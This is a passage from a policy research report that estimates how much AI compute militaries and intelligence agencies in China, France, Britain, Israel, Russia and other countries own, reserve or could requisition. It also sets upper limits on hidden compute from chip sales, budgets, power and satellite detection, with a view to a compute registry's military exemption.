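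Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry. Bloomberg News' *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* found that at least seven universities with links to the military or defense industry were seeking H200s. The Harbin order and Beihang's four A100s came inside servers from the American company Super Micro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

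Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 records from this year. Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s, or about $61,500 each, roughly two and a half times the price used in the earlier conversions. The chips were for its management school, so they may not be used to design missiles. Its cybersecurity school spent about the same amount renting H200 servers for seven months.

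Universities obtain these chips through ordinary commercial channels. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed by Nvidia as partners had won bids from blacklisted buyers with military ties. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons and one PLA unit. The records didn't show that every deal involved Nvidia products.

Procurement records rarely show which of a university's machines are reserved for defense projects and which are for general campus use, so the central estimate includes only a small allowance for universities outside the PLA.

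### Police and state security

Evidence about the security services is even scarcer. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, while the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Neither publishes a count of its AI chips.

C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes surveillance in Xinjiang, including a system that tracks vocational students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. The chips in its procurement documents fall below the performance threshold for US export controls. Police can analyze faces and license plates with large numbers of weak chips, many of which would not appear in Epoch AI's sales data.

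If police analyze 5 million camera feeds at once, and a chip with the power of an Nvidia T4 handles 30 feeds, they would need about 170,000 chips, equal to only about 12,000 H100e. This calculation is rough because the number of feeds is a guess and some cameras analyze images themselves. Police compute also doesn't belong in the military total, since estimates for other countries don't include it.

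C4ADS also found that China Telecom Xinjiang, part of a state-owned telecom company, operates at least four data centers in the region and provides services to organizations designated as military or intelligence agencies.

### Why ownership is a poor guide

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen the armed forces. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the military. State defense conglomerates and the Seven Sons universities were among the largest, but newer firms and other universities were also substantial suppliers. Private companies can therefore run military work on their own chips, and state-owned companies may use nearly all of theirs for civilian work.

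American lists of Chinese military companies don't show how much compute the PLA holds. The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs games and the messaging service WeChat, to its list in January 2025, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Counting all of Tencent's chips as military would make the PLA's holdings look enormous without identifying any military use of those chips.

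The state-owned telecom companies buy equipment on a much larger scale than anything in the PLA's public tenders. China Mobile agreed to buy up to 842 AI servers from Shenzhou Kuntai (神州鲲泰), a Digital China subsidiary, according to Moomoo's *神州数码:签署中国移动智算中心采购框架协议* (2024). That maximum is nearly twice the number of nodes in the NUDT cluster, and it covers only one supplier's sales to one telecom company. According to Shenzhou Kuntai, China Telecom planned to buy 156,000 servers of all kinds for 2024 and 2025, two-thirds of them from Chinese product lines.

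Local governments back computing centers too, and some of the restricted-chip projects that Baptista identified involved such ventures. A city might build a center to attract startups and later rent part of it to a defense laboratory without any change in ownership.

Beijing is trying to connect these scattered sites. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, which China launched in 2022 to pool computing capacity as an electrical grid pools power. Its target was 300 exaflops by 2025, or about 300,000 H100e if the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The network could make civilian capacity easier to find and redirect, though linked sites aren't the same as one large training cluster.

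The PLA can already rent civilian chips without taking them over. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time, probably on shared compute. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, a price for H800s in another recent contract, that would pay for 2 million hours, or about 230 chips running for a year.

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the Chinese government requisition civilian equipment, facilities and sites after a mobilization order, if state reserves can't meet the need in time. Owners have to comply, and the state owes them compensation. The law's definition of civilian resources is broad enough to include AI chips, though it doesn't mention them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work even without a mobilization order.

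### Small purchases or a vast reserve?

Nvidia presents PLA purchases as too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in the military records. He added that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has a strong reason to play down the military's interest because it wants permission to sell more chips to China, but Rizzo is right about the size of the known orders.

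US government bodies place more weight on the PLA's demand for American chips. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the Chinese military still relied on them, according to FDD (2025). According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a congressional commission found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips trailed Nvidia's and AMD's and that Beijing was trying to evade export controls. But dependence on American chips doesn't imply a large stock of them, because a laboratory can rely on just eight H100s if its software won't run on anything else.

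The PLA's small tenders are consistent with a vast civilian reserve, because they cover only current purchases and leave out the capacity the PLA could mobilize later. It is harder to tell whether the PLA already uses much more civilian capacity than its contracts show. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told Baptista that Washington should examine who ultimately uses the computing power and for what purpose.

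Several kinds of evidence would improve these estimates. Delivery records for Ascend servers could reveal a large owned stock that searches for Nvidia chips have missed. Floor plans or contracts showing locked military halls inside telecom data centers would raise the estimate of dedicated compute, and job records from companies like Paratera would give a better figure for shared use. Records of mobilization exercises could show whether local officials have lists of GPU clusters and practice moving military work onto them. If they do, the military could use the claimable compute much more readily than if it had only the legal power to take it.

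### Ranges for China

| H100e, late 2026 | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and their universities | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | Tenders for the low case; otherwise guesses |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | Guess |
| Ministry of State Security | 0 | 5,000 | 30,000 | Guess |
| **Owned** | **2,000** | **18,000** | **120,000** | Mostly guesses |
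| **Dedicated** | **1,000** | **20,000** | **150,000** | Guess |
| **Claimable** | **1.4 million** | **2.5 million** | **4.8 million** | Chip sales, production and smuggling estimates |

For the armed forces, the low case assumes that suppliers delivered only part of what the tenders requested. The central case starts with about 4,500 H100e from the tenders and the NUDT cluster, then roughly doubles that figure to account for secret purchases and Huawei chips. The compute in the high case would cost about $1.6 billion if the PLA bought 910Cs at the earlier price. Cost alone doesn't rule this case out, since that is less than 1 percent of one year's official defense budget.

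The nuclear laboratories have their own row because WireScreen's records include PLA-linked units working on nuclear explosion simulations, but no chip count is available for them. The dedicated estimate covers reserved telecom capacity and clusters that contractors or universities keep for defense work. Its central value is just under 1 percent of the national total, a share chosen because no better basis was available.

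The claimable row is rounded and includes the small amounts already in the other tiers, so adding it to them would count those amounts twice. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Beijing can't requisition data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Owned and dedicated compute together come to 38,000 H100e in the central case, or 0.09 percent of the world's 42 million, and 270,000 in the high case, or 0.64 percent.

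## Sizing military AI compute in other countries

France, Britain, Israel, Russia, Germany, NATO, India, South Korea and Japan together probably have about 24,000 H100e under military or intelligence control, a little over half of El Capitan's compute. France has the best-documented military machine of the group, and two independent figures confirm its chip count. The numbers for the others are mostly guesses, checked where possible against a contract value or a shipment.

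### France's nuclear weapons computers

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs the country's nuclear warheads. Its Military Applications Division runs simulations on EXA1-HE, a supercomputer built from Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type used in Los Alamos's Venado. The machine had 477 nodes at delivery, according to insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 Pflops NVIDIA Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024). *CEA Computing Complex Site Update* (Wiber, 2025) lists 672.

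The number of chips per node follows from the core count of 548,352 in TOP500's *Commissariat a l'Energie Atomique (CEA)*. A GH200 has 72 ordinary processor cores and 132 GPU units that the ranking also treats as cores, or 204 in all:

548,352 ÷ 204 = 2,688 chips

2,688 ÷ 672 = 4 chips per node

The division leaves no remainder, so the count is very likely right. Each GH200 counts as one H100, which gives EXA1-HE about 2,700 H100e. That is slightly more than Venado's total and 6 percent of El Capitan's. EXA1-HE belongs in the owned tier because the CEA's weapons division controls it.

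The division's other computers add almost no AI compute. An older part of EXA1 has 12,960 AMD processors, and Atos (2021) called it the largest system ever installed using only general-purpose processors. A separate center for classified work by defense partners has 768 processors of the same kind, and CEA lists no AI chips there. Tera-1000-2, a 2017 machine, used Intel chips that could do some AI work, but it equals only about 50 H100s, if it is still running.

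The CEA will also host Alice Recoque, a much larger European supercomputer with AMD's MI430X chips. It doesn't count as military compute because it will sit in the CEA's open-science center rather than its defense facility. Installation was due to start in 2026. France, the Netherlands, Greece and the European Union's supercomputing body are funding it, at a total cost of €554 million over five years, according to CEA's *Eviden deliver Alice Recoque new European Exascale supercomputer*.

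### Asgard

The French defense ministry has its own AI supercomputer, Asgard. The ministry awarded the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company, and Orange, the French telecom operator, in October 2024. It opened the machine on September 4, 2025, according to OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), and planned to have it fully working by the end of that year.

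Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. It has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearances maintain it. Both the armed forces and defense companies can use it. The Ministère des Armées (2024) described it as the most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI in Europe but gave no chip count. That claim could be true even if Asgard were smaller than EXA1-HE, which is for simulation and so isn't "dedicated to AI".

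Bertrand Rondepierre, who runs the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, gave one clue to its size. He told parliament in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defense in a roughly reasonable time would take the entire machine, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). He referred to the "current" computer, but he seems to have meant Asgard, which was still on order. He was answering a question about the scale of French investment.

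Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The table assumes that a "reasonable" training time is 100 days and that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Model to train | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 330 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
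| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10,500 |

The AI budget gives a looser limit. Sébastien Lecornu, then defense minister, told the same committee that it would be €300 million in 2025, up from €100 million the year before. He added that the money was not just for the supercomputer (Theatrum Belli, *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, 2024). At $1.10 to the euro, the whole €300 million would have bought racks with 15,000 to 19,000 H100e, and a quarter of it would have bought 3,700 to 4,700.

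A central estimate of 3,000 H100e, with a range of 300 to 10,000, fits both the training remark and the budget. At the top of the range, the machine would have cost more than half of the 2025 AI budget. Asgard belongs in the owned tier because Rondepierre spoke of a machine "we are buying". He also warned that it would be obsolete within a few years.

France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is harder to estimate. Lecornu put its 2025 budget at €480 million. Spending 5 percent of that on AI servers in a single year would buy 1,200 to 1,500 H100e. Adding 1,000 H100e for the DGSE and other unlisted machines, or up to 5,000 in the high case, brings French-owned compute to about 7,000 H100e, with a range of 3,000 to 18,000.

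French companies already have far more AI compute than the French state's military machines. NVIDIA reports that Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, has 18,000 "GB200 systems" in operation and is building a 44-megawatt data center in Bruyères-le-Châtel, the town where the CEA keeps its weapons computers. A GB200 can mean a unit with two Blackwell GPUs, but 36,000 of these GPUs would need about 75 megawatts. If the chips are for the new data center, the figure more likely means 18,000 GPUs. Those would equal 45,000 H100e, six times the central estimate for the state's military machines. AMIAD works with Mistral, but that doesn't make Mistral's chips military.

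### Britain

Britain rents most of its known military AI compute. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, ordered a Cray supercomputer called Vulcan in 2020. Vulcan, like the older part of EXA1, uses general-purpose processors and has no AI chips.

In 2021 the Financial Times reported that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had arranged for Amazon Web Services to host secret material for GCHQ and the two other main intelligence services, MI5 and MI6. Industry experts estimated the deal was worth £500 million to £1 billion over a decade, or about $65 million to $130 million a year. If the agencies spent all of that on renting AI chips, they could get 2,900 to 9,500 H100e. But they signed the deal before the boom in language models and wanted general storage and computing, so a fifth is a generous estimate of the share spent on AI chips. That would rent about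 600 to 1,900 H100e.

In September 2025, Google announced a £400 million contract with the Ministry of Defence for a cloud disconnected from the internet. Together the two contracts support a central estimate of 2,000 H100e of dedicated compute, or 10,000 if most of the money went to AI chips. GCHQ surely owns some accelerators too, but there is no chip count, power figure or purchase price, so the 2,000 H100e of owned compute in the table is a guess.

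Isambard-AI, a public research supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s, twice as many as EXA1-HE. A minister could probably get a defense project onto it without much trouble, but until that happens it counts as claimable compute.

### Israel

Israel's military relies heavily on American commercial clouds, and reporters have documented this in more detail than for any other country in this section. The Associated Press found in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Without a starting figure, that increase can't be converted into a number of chips. The other well-known figure, more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers, measures storage rather than compute.

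Reporting from August 2025 provides a better basis for an estimate. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. People in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". If calls average three minutes, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour. If one H100 transcribes speech 100 times faster than people talk, the unit would need 500 H100s to transcribe everything. Software that runs twice as fast would halve the number, and analyzing the transcripts with a large language model would raise it. The reports don't establish that the unit transcribed every call.

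In September 2025, after an internal review, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry but kept its other contracts with Israel. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the military's total use may barely have changed, and counting the work under both companies would double its apparent size.

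Amazon and Google also hold Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract from 2021 that covers the whole Israeli government, including the military. Most of Israel's rented capacity looks like shared compute. The unit's data was in a segregated part of Azure, but that doesn't show that Microsoft reserved any accelerators for it. The table includes a small amount of dedicated compute in case Microsoft or another provider did reserve some.

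### Russia

Russia can't legally buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips, so its military holdings depend on smuggling. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight accelerators, so the shipments contained about 8,900. The price, $270,000 per server, is about right for eight H100s.

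That figure counts one supplier's shipments to the whole country over five months. Russian banks and internet companies want the same chips, and the trade records didn't show who ended up with them. Russia's defense ministry has said it has a 16-petaflop supercomputer at its command center in Moscow, but a machine that fast from the mid-2010s would equal a few dozen H100s at most. For lack of better data, the central estimate for the armed forces, the security services and the nuclear weapons center at Sarov is 3,000 H100e, a third of what that one supplier smuggled in. Sanctions make a huge secret cluster unlikely, but they would not prevent a secret cluster of 20,000 H100s, a little more than twice what the supplier shipped.

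### Germany, NATO and Asia

Germany is buying the same sort of system as Britain. BWI, which runs the German armed forces' computers, agreed in 2025 to install Google's disconnected cloud in its own data centers, with two separate copies due by the end of 2027. NATO's communications agency signed a contract for the same product that November, for a training and analysis center in Poland. Neither announcement included the number of accelerators. The German hardware counts as owned or dedicated depending on who holds title to it, so the table allows for some of each.

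The reliable chip counts for India, South Korea and Japan are for civilian programs. India's government has subsidized access to about 38,000 GPUs for startups and researchers. South Korea planned to acquire up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs for public use, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 research machine has 6,128 H200s. All three countries have active military AI programs, but there is no good way to estimate the military share from these totals. The table lists 3,000 H100e of owned compute for the three countries combined, roughly the same as EXA1-HE.

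### When two governments' secrecy rules apply

American companies supply the classified clouds of several US allies, including Britain. In 2024, Australia signed a 2 billion Australian dollar agreement for Amazon to build it a Top Secret cloud. Australia planned to have it running in 2027, so it adds no compute yet.

These contracts can put one cluster under two governments' secrecy rules. If Amazon reserved 5,000 H100e for GCHQ at a data center in England, Britain would decide who could enter the building. But Amazon also runs secret regions for the CIA, and an inspector who learned how the company isolates the British site might learn something about the American ones. The United States could therefore object to a visit that Britain had approved. Britain would be responsible for declaring the site if the registry were organized by territory, and the United States would be if it were organized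 by company. If each government assumed that the other's exemption applied, neither would report the chips.

In a table of holdings, the 5,000 H100e should move from Amazon's commercial line to Britain's dedicated tier and shouldn't also appear among the chips reserved for American agencies.

The Guardian reported that much of the data that Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's Azure cloud was stored in the Netherlands. Dutch authorities could enter that commercial data center without asking Israel, and Microsoft could switch the services off. A disconnected cloud inside a military's own building gives more protection from both risks, which is part of why Britain, Germany and NATO want one.

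France went further by buying its own machine, Asgard, and keeping foreigners away from it. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* contrasts this with the Pentagon's greater use of classified clouds from several vendors. Asgard still depends on American suppliers, although only France can admit an inspector once the hardware is installed. The chair of the parliamentary defense committee worried that choosing HPE over the French company Atos would harm French sovereignty, and Rondepierre said France had little choice but to buy Nvidia's GPUs.

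### Combined range

Each cell gives a central estimate in H100e for late 2026, with the range in brackets. We set shared use outside Israel at under 100 H100e per row because office chatbots need little compute. GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users needed only about 40 H100e.

| Holder | Owned | Dedicated | Shared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7,000 (3,000–18,000) | 500 (0–3,000) | Under 100 | Good for EXA1-HE, fair for Asgard |
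| Britain | 2,000 (0–15,000) | 2,000 (500–10,000) | Under 100 | Contract values only |
| Israel | 2,000 (0–15,000) | 1,000 (0–10,000) | 500 (100–5,000) | Good on suppliers, poor on chips |
| Russia | 3,000 (200–20,000) | 1,000 (0–5,000) | Under 100 | One smuggling route |
| Germany and NATO bodies | 500 (0–5,000) | 500 (0–5,000) | Under 100 | Contracts without chip counts |
| India, South Korea and Japan | 3,000 (0–20,000) | 1,000 (0–10,000) | Under 100 | Guess |
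| **Total** | **17,500 (3,200–93,000)** | **6,000 (500–43,000)** | **About 600 (100–5,500)** | |

The total across the three tiers is about 24,000 H100e, or 0.06 percent of the 42 million sold worldwide by the end of September 2026. The low case is about 4,000 H100e, or 0.01 percent. The high case is about 141,000, or 0.34 percent, and assumes every country is at the top of its range. A published chip count for Asgard would remove most of the uncertainty in the French estimate, but the high case would still be above 120,000 H100e.

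## Setting a ceiling on what secrecy could hide

US defense and intelligence agencies could be hiding at most about 400,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the world's AI compute, without contradicting public data. For China the limit is about 500,000 H100e, or 1.2 percent. If every major objection to these limits were right, the limits would rise to about 2 percent for the US and 3 percent for China.

"Hidden" compute here means chips that agencies own, or that companies reserve for them, and that no public source attributes to them. Chip sales, budgets, power supplies and direct observation each limit how much of it there could be. The estimates in this section are upper limits, and the real holdings are probably much smaller. The earlier high cases for the United States include only about 206,000 H100e that public documents don't identify.

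### Chips

A chip maker records revenue for every chip it sells, so a secret purchase should appear in its sales totals even if the buyer's name doesn't. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used this fact to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. They started with 20.2 million chips sold by the end of 2025, a number that matches Epoch AI's total in H100e. Of these, 15.7 million belonged to companies Epoch AI could name, 1.12 million had gone to China through official channels, and 3.36 million had other owners. They judged that researchers could trace much of this last group too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

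Epoch AI doesn't show how it got to a million, but its other figures allow a rough check. Nvidia shipped about 8 million H100e of compute in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2024. Sovereign AI projects accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so they probably took about 1.2 million H100e.

| "Other" owners, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Total | 3.4 million |
| Sovereign AI projects | −1.2 million |
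| Smuggled chips in China | −0.66 million |
| Tesla | −0.12 million |
| **Remainder** | **1.4 million** |

The remainder still includes many neoclouds and businesses that buy their own servers. CoreWeave cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, which would put those 15 below 850,000 H100e. Subtracting 850,000 would leave about 570,000. But some of those neoclouds may already be counted in the sovereign AI row, and CoreWeave had an obvious incentive to cite a comparison that favored it, so 1.4 million is the safer upper limit.

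That is 7 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The same share of the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026 would be 2.9 million. The share may have grown since, because Nvidia said customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January.

This limit works poorly for rented compute. Chips in Amazon's classified regions count as Amazon's, so they aren't in the remainder. Epoch AI also estimates how Nvidia's sales divide among the hyperscalers. One percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 sales is about 80,000 H100e, nearly twice the compute of El Capitan. When Epoch AI reconciled its evidence for that year, it raised Amazon's share by one point and lowered Google's by one. A large classified order could go unnoticed within errors of that size, or within Epoch AI's larger uncertainty about Amazon's own chips.

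For China, the sales data don't separate buyers, so the upper limit starts at the whole national stock of about 2.5 million H100e. Most of that can't be military, since Chinese companies train and run their own leading models. A generous assumption is that a fifth of the stock, or 500,000 H100e, has gone to the military and security services without outsiders noticing. That fraction is a judgment, and no published breakdown supports a fifth over a tenth or a third.

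### Money

Congress funds American intelligence through two budgets, the National Intelligence Program and the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports tactical military operations. Together they received $101.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

The government requested $115.5 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2026, with $81.9 billion for the national program and $33.6 billion for the military one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The military program received $30.9 billion, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reported, and the Pentagon said it would release no further details. If the national program received its full request, the combined total was $112.8 billion.

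Most of this money has to pay for things like satellites and salaries. The agencies' $9 billion chip request was equal to 8 percent of the combined total. As a generous limit, suppose they had secretly spent 5 percent of both budgets on AI data centers in each of the last three fiscal years:

($106.3 billion + $101.1 billion + $112.8 billion) × 5% ≈ $16 billion

$16 billion ÷ $40,000 per H100e = 400,000 H100e

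At $50,000 per H100e, the limit would be 320,000 H100e. Those prices, used earlier for new data centers, still look reasonable. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a cost of $9 billion for a site with 199,000 H100e, or about $45,000 each. Renting gives a similar limit, since 5 percent of the 2026 total would be enough to rent 250,000 to 410,000 H100e for a year at commercial prices.

Spending $16 billion would have been hard to reconcile with the agencies' behavior, because it is nearly twice what they asked for to fix their chip shortage. The National Intelligence Program's budget also wasn't growing fast enough to absorb a purchase that large easily. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) shows the same request as the year before.

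This ceiling would be too low if the agencies already had suitable buildings, because they would then need only server racks, and $16 billion would buy 720,000 to 910,000 H100e. But a lack of suitable buildings was one of their main problems in the spring. A bigger gap is that the calculation omits secret spending outside the two intelligence budgets, especially at the Pentagon.

Budgets are less useful for setting a ceiling on China, because it would reach the limit on chips first. At the earlier price for Huawei chips, 5 percent of the official defense budget each year for three years would buy more than 900,000 H100e, not counting the cost of buildings to house them.

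### Power

The NSA planned about 125 megawatts for its two known data centers in Utah and Maryland. The earlier conversion gave 600,000 to 1 million H100e per gigawatt of site power, and the newest commercial sites are now close to the top of that range. Epoch AI lists 1.02 million H100e on 824 megawatts of IT power at Stargate Abilene, and 1.11 million on 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. That is about 1.2 million per gigawatt of IT power. Across the 96 sites Epoch AI covers, total site power is 30 percent higher than IT power, which brings the figure down to a little over 900,000 per gigawatt. Rounding up to 1 million gives a safe limit for the NSA:

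0.125 gigawatts × 1 million H100e per gigawatt = 125,000 H100e

The NSA could reach this ceiling only by filling both sites with the newest AI chips and stopping everything else it does there. The earlier high estimate for these sites, 44,000 H100e, is about a third of the ceiling.

The NSA may have added power since it drew up those plans, and doubling the supply would double the limit. The calculation also leaves out the CIA and the other agencies. It can't include the classified cloud either without a figure for how much power Amazon's existing classified regions use.

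Still, power is a good check on very large claims. A secret fleet of 1 million H100e would need at least a gigawatt, eight times what the NSA planned for both sites. Even the 400,000 H100e that the intelligence budgets might have paid for would need at least 400 megawatts, more than three times the NSA's planned supply.

There is no comparable limit for China, because the power supplies of its large secret data centers, if it has any, aren't public.

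### Observation

Outsiders can look for undeclared data centers using satellite images, electricity records and construction permits. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, reviewed how small a site these methods could detect. They concluded that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100e.

That threshold comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a classifier on satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A 10-megawatt AI data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and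 Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

Electricity records are less specific. A utility would notice a constant 10-megawatt load, but many other customers have one. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100,000 H100s would stand out more because it would need over ten times as much power.

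The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. High-resolution images let analysts identify data halls, substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, and follow construction over months. Case studies of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus found discrepancies between the companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. According to the study, satellite images can't show the chips but are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

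Public maps of data centers are still far from complete, so a site's absence from them is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered by November 2025, and that local rules limit which construction records researchers can see. The map has since grown to 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. At the compute per gigawatt of Google Omaha and Stargate Abilene, the mapped sites would hold 13 to 19 million H100e, or 30 to 45 percent of all AI compute sold by September 2026.

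Governments can search much more thoroughly. Imaging all of China once would cost around $144 million at $15 per square kilometer, about the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. People also reveal things that satellite images can't. For example, the officials who described the Grace Blackwell shortage gave outsiders some information about the chips inside classified data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that suppliers' records can help, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides AI chips.

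Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. To turn that into a national limit, suppose a site with 100,000 H100e has a 50 percent chance of staying unnoticed for its first few years. The chance that four such sites all stay unnoticed is then:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

So 400,000 H100e is a reasonable limit for undiscovered sites in either country. The 50 percent is a guess, and the four outcomes wouldn't be independent, since one leak might expose a whole program. Many smaller sites would also be harder to find than four big ones, though each would need its own builders, suppliers and staff.

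Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programs involved all ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon. That is mildly reassuring about large secret projects, but an AI data center becomes useful much sooner than a nuclear weapons program.

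The biggest weakness of observation is that it finds buildings but doesn't identify who uses them. An analyst with a perfect map of American data centers might still not know which ones contain classified cloud regions. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, describes a network of more than 250 AI data centers in China. The 400,000 limit covers only undiscovered sites, so it wouldn't apply to military chips inside one of those data centers.

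### Combining the limits

| Maximum hidden H100e | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.9 million | 500,000 |
| Money | 400,000 | Over 900,000 |
| Power, at known secret sites | 125,000 | No usable figure |
| Observation, at undiscovered sites | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| **Limit on the total** | **400,000** | **500,000** |
| **Share of the world's 42 million** | **1.0%** | **1.2%** |

The power and observation figures each cover only some of the places where military chips could be, so they can't set a ceiling on the total. The tightest limit that applies to both owned and rented compute is money for the United States and the supply of chips for China.

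If the world total were only 28 million H100e, the low end of its range, the shares would be 1.4 and 1.8 percent. China's limit also depends on the estimate of its national stock. At the high end, 4.8 million H100e, a fifth would be 960,000 H100e.

A share of 1 percent could still be important, because the 400,000 H100e would make a frontier-scale cluster if most of them were in one place. That is less likely, because a site of that size would need hundreds of megawatts of power, which would make it easier to detect.

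### How far the objections loosen the limits

An agency might buy through contractors to keep its name off orders. The chip maker would still record the sale and the agency would still have to pay the contractor, so this would affect the American limit mainly through timing. A cloud company can build first and collect rent for years afterward. Amazon's planned government expansion could eventually hold about 1 million H100e. If a tenth of that were already running in classified regions, ahead of any payments, it would add 100,000 H100e to the limit.

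Secret Pentagon programs outside the intelligence budgets are a more serious problem. Spending 5 percent of the Pentagon's $98.7 billion classified request each year for three years would buy up to 370,000 H100e. That figure almost certainly overstates the gap, because the Pentagon's budget includes much of the intelligence money and the calculation counts some of it twice.

Older chips matter much less. The sales data would not include a stockpile of Nvidia chips that an agency bought before 2022, but even 100,000 A100s and 100,000 V100s would add only 38,000 H100e, or less than 0.1 percent of the world total. The power and observation limits would not apply to chips in storage, but those chips can't train anything until someone installs them.

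For China, domestic chips are the strongest objection. If Huawei's output in the first nine months of 2026 matched the earlier high estimate rather than the central one, and all the extra chips went to the military and security services, they would have another 700,000 H100e. At $26,000 per H100e, the chips alone would cost about $18 billion, and running them would take at least 700 megawatts, probably more. This is unlikely, but the production data are too poor to rule it out.

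Chips from smaller Chinese designers, including the PLA's defense university, could add more, but probably not much, since the university's Tianhe machines have modest AI capacity.

| H100e | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit before objections | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Cloud capacity built ahead of payment | +100,000 | Already in the national stock |
| Other secret Pentagon programs | +370,000 | Not applicable |
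| Older stockpiled chips | +38,000 | +38,000 |
| Extra Huawei production | Not applicable | +700,000 |
| **Loosened limit** | **About 910,000** | **About 1.24 million** |
| **Share of world total** | **2.2%** | **2.9%** |

The American figure would fall by about 40% if the Pentagon's other secret programs turned out to have bought few AI chips. A reliable count of Huawei's production could cut the Chinese figure by more than half.

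## Working out what a military exemption would leave undeclared

If a registry exempted only the chips that armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons agencies own, it would miss about 0.24 percent of the world's AI compute. Exempting reserved commercial capacity too would raise that to about 0.4 percent. Exempting every facility that hosts defense work could raise it to 18 percent, and conceivably 72 percent, because the Pentagon's suppliers own most of the world's AI chips.

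A small percentage can still be a large amount of compute. The 0.24 percent is about 100,000 H100e, and a single cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ training operations in a month.

### How existing clauses treat military work

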